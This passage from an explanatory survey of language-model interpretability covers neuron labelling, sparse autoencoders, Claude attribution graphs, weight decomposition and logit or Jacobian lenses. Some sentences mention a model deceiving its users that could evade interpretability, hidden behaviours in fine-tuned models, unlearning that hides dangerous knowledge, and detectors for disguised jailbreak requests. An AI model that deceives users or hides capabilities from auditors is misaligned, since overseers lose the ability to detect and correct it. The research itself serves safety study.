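For the neurons that still seem to have several meanings, Cammarata proposes a process called recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings during training, each developing from an older one. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

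A determined person can connect almost any two things, so a story of recursive generalization told after the fact is hard to refute. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and spreads to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. The idea is much more convincing if researchers can watch the offshoots appear one after another during training, as Cammarata says he has, or if a description predicts how the neuron responds to inputs that nobody has tried yet.

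### Language models neuron by neuron

Neurons in a gated MLP can have negative as well as positive activations, so each neuron has two "poles" and may respond to different things at each. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

These percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, as the essay makes clear. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool listed some of its activations as unrelated, but on inspection the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The studies behind the 1.7% and 90% figures used different models, tools and criteria, as the Chinese outlet DeepTech深科技 points out in *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？*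 (2026) ("Is AI about to crack the AI black box?"), so the figures don't show that interpretability has risen by that much since 2023.

Blind tests give more informative results. One AI agent studies a neuron and writes a description of it. A second agent, which has no access to the neuron, uses the description to write new passages that should activate the neuron and similar ones that should not. DeepTech深科技 reports that in a test of 200 randomly chosen neurons, 76% of the passages meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. These figures cover only the descriptions that the team could evaluate.

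The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. It first examined how many neurons matter at any one time in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, the average error of its predictions, rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for instance, would rise to 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 0.135 to 0.128. Someone trying to explain a prediction can therefore ignore most of the weak activations, which tend to be the ones that look incoherent.

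The team then traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that greatly outweighed the others. Some were "genuinely polysemantic" but had only a few roles.

Three tests measured how good the descriptions were:

- **Detection:** given the description, a judge model decided whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text.
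- **Simulation:** the team switched the neuron off, which raised the loss, and then put in activations that a model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired.
- **Writing:** agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because random text makes the test easy. Suppose a neuron fires in 10 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. The judge would find nine or ten of the right passages and wrongly flag about 500 others. It is also much easier to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one than from one about Utah. The earlier blind test was harder because its wrong passages were similar to the right ones.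 The simulation test is better still, since it checks the description against the neuron's role in the model.

Another check would be to run the whole procedure on an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for random networks. (The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotions in a dead salmon.) They recommend testing every finding against explicit alternatives.

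### How many neurons a token needs

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity results all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it found the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

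| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, to about 1.3 million. If each neuron had a perfect ten-word description, the descriptions of the neurons in that share would still come to nearly three million words for one token in the largest model.

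Tigges and colleagues' figure of 7.8% of neurons kept also excludes the neurons in an expert that processes every token, which they left unchanged. With those neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, according to inneratom-ai's calculation. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

The way the router sorts tokens among experts may also make mixture-of-experts models look tidier than they are. If the router sends an expert mostly computer code, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialize in code. In two of these models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program sorted the tokens instead, so much of the apparent tidiness came from the sorting. The study did not include this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

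The title of the inneratom-ai post claims more than its neuron counts can support. Cammarata mainly claims that each neuron has a coherent job, which could be true however many neurons are active at once. A larger model with more specialized neurons might well use more of them per token. The post's team plans to test the 90% figure separately by labelling neurons. The counts also apply to predicting text in general. Explaining one particular answer may take far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai credits Transluce researchers with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful.

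### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most attempts to label neurons look at what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what an active neuron adds to the residual stream, and used a method called the Jacobian lens to translate this output into words.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to mentions of the fourth Gospel's author and also to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The link between them becomes clear from the neuron's output, where it favours the token "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron, of the kind that much earlier work relied on, doesn't mention John.

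In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. So a neuron's inputs can be confusing even when its output is clear, and a good label should cover both.

Single facts are spread across more neurons. To make the model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact. For the Eiffel Tower, there might be neurons for France, for capital cities and for famous landmarks, each raising the probability of "Paris" a little. The idealized Eiffel Tower neuron, with its one large weight to "Paris", would then be a rare exception. This also suggests how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without any neuron representing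 two unrelated things.

### Superposition in the stream

Even if the neurons are as tidy as Cammarata believes, the model may have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained model compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. One reason is that compression is more necessary in the stream. In the largest Gemma 3 model, about 1.3 million neurons add their outputs to a stream of 5,376 dimensions, or roughly 250 neurons per dimension. Linsefors also expects that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would not be worthwhile.

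The pentagon fits this division fairly well. The two numbers in h do not go through a ReLU, so they resemble coordinates of the stream more than neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* also included a second kind of model, with a ReLU in the hidden layer, and found superposition there too. Superposition can therefore occur in neurons, but a toy model cannot show how common it is in Qwen or Llama.

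Superposition in the stream would limit what one can learn from a complete set of neuron labels. The direct connection between an early neuron and a later one is the dot product of the first neuron's output weights and the second's input weights. Because so many neurons share the stream, many of these products will be well away from zero by accident. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies such accidental connections, which can join components that are never active together. Someone with a correct label for every neuron could therefore read the weights between them and find a circuit that the model never uses. Turner and colleagues still regard neurons as polysemantic, but this problem would remain even if each neuron had a single meaning.

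### Labelled neurons and an understood network

Reactions to Cammarata's essay varied widely. According to an October 2026 Newsroom America article summarizing MIT Technology Review's reporting, one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and in the words of IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), thinks it "stretches 'readable' too far". There is commercial interest too, as OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's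 work.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's internals, Newsroom America reports. This need not conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata was estimating how many neurons have a function one can describe, while Hilton was estimating how much of what goes on inside the model anyone can explain.

In the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, an engineer can describe every transistor perfectly as a switch, but nobody would learn from these descriptions how the chip adds two numbers. Neuron labels are more informative than "this is a switch", but they also leave out how the parts work together. If 286,000 neurons are active on one token, they form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs surely don't matter, but we can't tell from the labels alone which ones do. Cammarata himself says it is still an open question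 how much combinations of neurons matter.

Olah, in *The Next Five Hurdles*, had raised the same difficulty about sparse autoencoders. Even after researchers have broken a large model into understandable pieces, they still have to use those pieces to understand the whole. If Cammarata is right, the network already comes in such pieces, so researchers could skip the difficult and error-prone step of breaking it up, but they would still have to work out how the pieces fit together.

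Labels might also fail in the situations that worry people most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters argues that the value of Goodfire's results depends on the texts the team used. The post suggests testing the descriptions on less familiar material, such as random gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and puzzles whose rules the model has to work out from the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

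Neurons have done reasonably well in some practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output to the stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods Shone and Dunlap tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it. These tasks required only enough knowledge of the relevant neurons, not an explanation of the whole network.

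## Sparse features and attribution graphs in Claude

Between 2023 and 2025, the main tool for explaining the internals of language models was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on a model's activations. Anthropic used it on its Claude models, first to list their features and later to diagram how one feature influences another.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x, such as the residual stream at one token, and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. Each entry, or feature, has a direction dᵢ, which is a list of numbers as long as x. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and the decoder adds up the directions in those proportions:

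$$f_i=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

The dictionary has many more features than x has numbers, so there are many ways to write the same x. Training looks for the cheapest one by minimizing

$$\text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second is a charge for using features, and the researcher sets its rate, λ. (The length of dᵢ is in the formula because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the charge by making every f tiny and every d huge.)

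Suppose the stream has two numbers and the dictionary has three features of length 1: "Paris" at (1, 0), "towers" at (0, 1) and "Eiffel Tower" at (0.6, 0.8). With x = (3, 4), λ = 1 and b = 0, the options include these:

| Features used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Charge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| "Paris" at 3, "towers" at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| "Eiffel Tower" at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
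| "Eiffel Tower" at 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The last option has the lowest loss. An encoder can produce it with weights of (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −0.5 for "Eiffel Tower", since 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5, as long as it keeps the other two features at zero. The penalty makes the autoencoder use one feature instead of two, but it also makes the reconstruction slightly too weak. With λ at 10, using no features would give the lowest loss.

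The autoencoder is trained without labels. It learns a separate feature for the Eiffel Tower if this lowers the loss over the whole training text. Otherwise, it represents the tower with its features for "Paris" and "towers".

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In May 2024, it was still unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were inactive on every token in a sample of 10 million, leaving about 12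 million that were active at least once.

Some of the features were very specific. One activated most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and it also responded to pictures of the bridge, although Anthropic had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responded to tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower. Features with similar meanings tended to have similar directions. Anthropic found features for two other San Francisco landmarks, Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square, near a Golden Gate Bridge feature.

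The team then fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activation. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the resulting model, which the public could try for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day, and when users asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually said the Golden Gate Bridge.

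This is good evidence that the direction can make the model talk about the bridge, but much weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths, because its activation normally never reaches ten times the maximum.

### How features get their labels

A feature has no label at first, and people usually choose one by reading the passages that activate it most. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these passages are unrepresentative. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text is usually irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own scoring system, because weak activations are much more common than strong ones. The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". One reply was that strong activations matter more, since removing weak ones harms the model's predictions less. The label therefore fairly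 describes the feature's most important uses, but not everything it does.

With millions of features, people can't read all the passages, so a language model usually writes the labels. Anyone can see the results for open models on Neuronpedia. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site handles Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's free collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Li, Wen and colleagues used the dictionaries for the 2-billion-parameter model, one of 16,384 features for each of 26 layers, or about 426,000 features. Neuronpedia runs 36,864 passages of 128 tokens through the model and shows examples at several levels of activation for each feature. GPT-4o-mini then writes a label from the strongest examples. The passages total about 4.7 million tokens, so a feature for something that turns up once in 10 million tokens may have no good example.

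Visitors can also type in their own sentence and see which features it activates. This is a good way to check the labels, because the activated features do not always match their descriptions. Li and colleagues consider the automatic labels quick but not robust. Their own tool lets users search for a concept, test the features it finds on new sentences, and amplify those features to see whether the model's output changes as expected.

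The effect of turning up a feature is easier to judge in image generators because it appears in the picture. In 2024, Surkov, Wendler and others trained sparse autoencoders on several transformer blocks of SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator from Stability AI. They found that the features were interpretable and that changing their activations changed the image. One block mainly affected composition, another local detail, and a third colour, lighting and style.

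### Attribution graphs, step by step

A list of features does not show how they combine to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a method for tracing how features activate one another on a single prompt. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram with features as its nodes and their effects on each other as arrows.

The first step is to replace the model's MLPs with something easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders, which take the same input as an MLP and are trained to predict its output using a few active features. A sparse autoencoder would not work here because it reconstructs activations at one place and leaves out how the model computed them. Their transcoders were "cross-layer", meaning that a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For Claude 3.5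 Haiku, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the substitute built with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original model on only 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than average because it left out tokens that the model had predicted with high confidence. To make up for these errors when studying a single prompt, the researchers add a correction at every layer equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained.

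Next, they freeze the attention weights at the values the original model computed for the prompt. They do the same with the scaling factors in the Norm steps. After that, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers lie between one feature and the next, so the effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is simply

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where a is the activation of the source and w is the total weight of all direct routes between the two. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature. It contributes 3. If a "state" feature adds 0.8 and an error node takes away 0.3, the "Texas" feature receives 3.5 in total, and it becomes active if this is above its threshold.

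Even a short prompt can produce millions of such links, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the links' signs, rescales the links into each node to shares that add up to 1, and multiplies the shares along each path to the output. If "Dallas" supplies half of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to the output node, that path has a strength of 0.3. The program then removes nodes with little total influence on the output. How much to remove is a judgment call. For one prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

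Finally, a person reads the remaining features, labels them and combines similar ones into "supernodes". In a prompt containing the word "Digital", for example, three features responded to that word in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped them. They also tried to automate the grouping, but none of the methods they tried could produce all the groups they needed.

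### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a connection between Dallas and Austin.

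In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activated a group of features the researchers called "say a capital". Both groups then raised the probability of "Austin", partly through a further group called "say Austin". The graph also had a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Since the graph describes the substitute model, the team tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. Pushing the "Dallas" features to negative values weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and Claude named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

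In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If Claude had relied only on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin, replacing the Texas features should have made no difference. Swaps also worked with places that aren't US states, though some required making the replacement features stronger.

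### A rhyme chosen in advance

Claude can start looking for a rhyme before it writes the line, even though it produces one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to complete a couplet with a first line ending in "grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line.

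Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Claude end the line with "habit" instead. The team also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the injected word. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the target seems to have been partly an idea and not just a word. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

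### What the graphs leave out

These examples are successes chosen from a larger number of attempts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs give them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then the published explanation covers only a small part of what the model does.

Some failures come from the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

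Frozen attention causes a different kind of failure. One multiple-choice question asked what year the Second World War ended, and the correct answer, 1945, was option B. The graph traced Claude's answer "B" back to the letter B in the question. It left out how the model had picked that option over the other two, because this happened in the computation of the attention weights. A graph also shows only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature that something else has switched off. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and it may invent an answer when a familiar name suppresses them.

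*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed the attention problem four months later. Queries and keys are each approximately sums of contributions from features, so an attention score can be split into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. If 200 features are active at each position, they form 40,000 pairs, so this method also needs heavy pruning.

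Outsiders can't inspect Claude's internals, but they can make attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for this, and Neuronpedia hosts a version that runs in a web browser.

### How much a dictionary captures

The simplest test of a dictionary is to replace the model's real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and see how much worse the model gets. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) reports that even with an autoencoder of 16 million features, replacing the activations of a single layer made GPT-4 predict text only as well as it had after 10% of its training.

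Most of the improvement in a model's loss comes early in training, so this is less bad than it sounds. In Braun and colleagues' small model, a fall to 27% of the training corresponds to a rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.84, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 6.7% to 5.8%. But during the last 90% of its training, GPT-4 presumably learned many of the abilities that people most want to explain.

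Larger dictionaries reduce the error but create another problem, feature splitting. In the worked example, a separate "Eiffel Tower" entry gives a lower training loss than "Paris" and "towers" together. By the same logic, a larger dictionary can lower the loss a little more with one entry for the tower in travel guides and another for the tower in engineering texts. Ameisen and colleagues used twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" to look for a "say 'during'" feature. No feature was active on all twelve, and larger transcoders had more specialized features. Specialized features can also leave gaps in general ones. For example, a feature for US cities might cover all of them except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features.

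A larger dictionary also doesn't simply add features to those in a smaller one. The LessWrong post looked for 22 safety-related features from Anthropic's 1-million-feature dictionary among the features published for the 34-million-feature one, and found only 7 in some form. A commenter doubted that Anthropic's published list was exhaustive and was 80% confident that searching the whole larger dictionary would turn up counterparts for at least some of the 22. "Matryoshka" autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones to try to keep general and specialized features side by side.

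In 2025, Heap and others trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the features scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained models. A high score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has captured anything the model learned. One explanation is that a random network still preserves information about which words are in the text, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Eiffel" in it. If so, the result doesn't cast doubt on features like the ones for planned rhymes, because a random network doesn't plan rhymes.

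An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well without finding the model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what the autoencoders should find. Three of the four types they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Real activations may be easier or harder. Still, the 65% of variance explained that Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Sonnet is not enough evidence by itself that most of the features found are the model's own.

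### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Google DeepMind had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 its interpretability team asked whether these autoencoders outperformed simpler tools at anything useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested them on detecting harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model, including requests disguised with tricks that were absent from the detector's training data. They hoped that a detector built on a few meaningful features would work better against new tricks than one with access to the full activations.

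The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations, was almost perfect even on the new tricks. A detector using a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The features did help the team notice an accidental difference in formatting between its harmful and harmless examples.

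This, along with other groups' negative results, led the team to deprioritize basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues kept them as a tool but suspected that the field had put too much effort into them. They listed some "signs of life", including removing unwanted concepts from image generators.

The Anthropic researcher Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not have done best on this test, since relying on a few concepts doesn't necessarily make a detector better. The DeepMind researchers replied that such a large gap still suggested the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts. I think both points can stand, because the test provides little evidence about whether the features are real but a good deal about whether they are worth using for this purpose. By the end of the exchange, the participants broadly agreed that sparse autoencoders are more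 like clustering, which sorts data into groups, than a method for finding the model's true directions. Marks had already been using them that way and thought that vague, approximate interpretability should already be useful.

### Taking the weights apart

As of 2026, nothing has clearly replaced these methods. Some researchers have returned to studying neurons. Others, including Braun and colleagues at Goodfire, decompose the model's weights instead of its activations, so that the parts belong to the original model rather than a substitute model.

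Their method, VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents. Each one measures how strongly a direction v is present in its input, by taking a dot product, and outputs another direction u scaled by the result. With v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), the input (3, 4) gives a dot product of 3 and an output of (0, 6). VPD trains the subcomponents so that the model needs as few of them as possible on any one token.

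"Needs" is hard to define. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to some number and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one would ruin the output, so a method that only tested removing both would wrongly classify them as unnecessary. VPD therefore requires that the unneeded subcomponents can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without damaging the output. During training, an adversary (another optimization process) searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

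Braun and colleagues tried this on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. Allowing more subcomponents did not increase the number in use, so the method seems to avoid feature splitting. It also works on attention, where transcoders don't apply. Goodfire reports pairs of query and key subcomponents, spread over several heads, that together make the model attend to the previous token. The team was also able to change the model's use of emoticons by editing the relevant weights by hand.

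VPD's other advantages over transcoders are modest. It needed fewer active parts for the same accuracy when each method was trained in its usual way, but this advantage disappeared when the training goals were matched. The decomposition withstood 20 steps of adversarial search reasonably well but broke down completely by 160. Braun and colleagues doubt, however, that complete robustness would be desirable.

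Size is the more obvious problem, since Kimi K3 has about 40,000 times as many parameters as this model. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large remainder. A commenter on the forum version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raised the deeper worry that the method could miss circuits for deception, because it looks for parts that matter on few tokens and a model that was deceiving its users might use those circuits almost all the time.

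### The model's part in a finished graph

Lindsey and colleagues call their published diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications". Each of the few boxes in the Dallas diagram represents a group of features that a person selected and named. One of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas. In a graph about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan, because it seemed to play the right role in that prompt.

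People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels thoroughly only for addition, where they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that they had made many mistakes when they relied on example texts alone. For instance, they had thought one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be much less reliable for something like subtly different kinds of refusal, where no such check exists.

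The graph also depends on the type of transcoder. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks about Copenhagen, a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, but it also hid a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthened each other. If Claude has such a loop, the simpler cross-layer graph is less faithful to the model.

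Interventions limit how wrong an interpretation can be, but some are stricter tests than others. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which is good practice. However, they usually changed whole groups at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic, because the method holds activations in the earlier layers at the values the graph implies. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answer.

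By that standard, the step through Texas is part of the model's computation, since Claude output "Sacramento" after the swap and would have done so whatever the features were called. The people who drew the diagram added the neat boxes and chose to put the route through Texas in the foreground and the direct link from Dallas in the background. It would be worth giving the same unlabelled graph to several researchers and comparing their diagrams.

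## Translating internal states into words

People chose the labels in the Dallas diagram after reading example texts. Other methods get the words from a language model. The simplest multiplies an internal state by a matrix already in the model, and the most ambitious trains a second model to write a paragraph about the state.

### The logit lens

A model normally applies its unembedding only to the stream after the last block. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies it to the stream h after an earlier layer ℓ, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

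$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary entry. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Paris", "Rome" and "the", and the stream has two numbers. On the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the stream at "in" is (1, −2) at an early layer and (2, 1) at a late one. Leaving out Norm for simplicity, the lens gives these results:

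| Word | Row of W_U | Score, late | Probability, late | Score, early | Probability, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.84 | −1 | 0.02 |
| Rome | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.98 |
| the | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.04 | −5 | 0.00 |

The early reading gives a wrong answer high probability, even though the model may already have worked out the right one. Suppose the remaining layers only rotate the stream by a quarter turn, which changes (1, −2) into (2, 1). The early state then already contains everything needed for "Paris", but in coordinates that don't match the unembedding. The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. This is roughly true near the end, where only a few layers have yet to add to the stream, but much less true early on.

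In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt whose answer was "red" and whose unstated intermediate step was "Mars". The lens produced both words in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" below about 58% of the model's depth.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and others introduced in 2023, adds a learned matrix and a learned list of constants for each layer. Training adjusts them until the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This can correct the coordinates, but it also biases the readout towards the final answer before the model has reached it. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and mostly displaced "Mars". Gurnee and colleagues found that the learned matrix changed almost nothing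 in roughly the first third of the layers. The tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens there only because of its constants, which are the same for every input.

### Activation patching

A correct readout of "Paris" doesn't show that the model uses what the lens found. Activation patching can test this. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the stream after every layer, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher then repeats the second run, but at one layer replaces the stream at "Colosseum" with the saved stream from "Tower" before the remaining layers run. If the answer changes to "Paris", the later layers used something in the copied state.

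The researcher then repeats this at other layers and positions. If the standard account of factual recall is right, copying the state of the landmark's last token should work in early layers and stop working once attention has moved the information to "in". Copying the state at "in" after the last layer always works, but this is uninformative because that state alone determines the answer.

The change may also be partial. Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 on the Eiffel prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 2 after patching. The patch has then recovered (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75%, of the difference.

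The state at "Tower" may contain information about iron, height and the French language as well as Paris, so successfully patching the whole state doesn't show that the part the lens translated as "Paris" caused the effect. A stricter test changes only that part.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, designed the Jacobian lens for both reading and changing internal states. (Shone and Dunlap used it to find what neurons add to the stream.) For each layer, it replaces all the later layers with one matrix:

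$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(s)}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each entry measures how much one number in the final stream at position s changes when one number in the stream at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly. 𝔼 is an average over positions t, positions s at or after t, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. In practice, the lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer before the end, which made the readouts slightly cleaner.

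In the three-word example, J is the quarter turn. It changes (1, −2) into (2, 1), so the lens gives "Paris" a probability of 0.84 at the early layer too.

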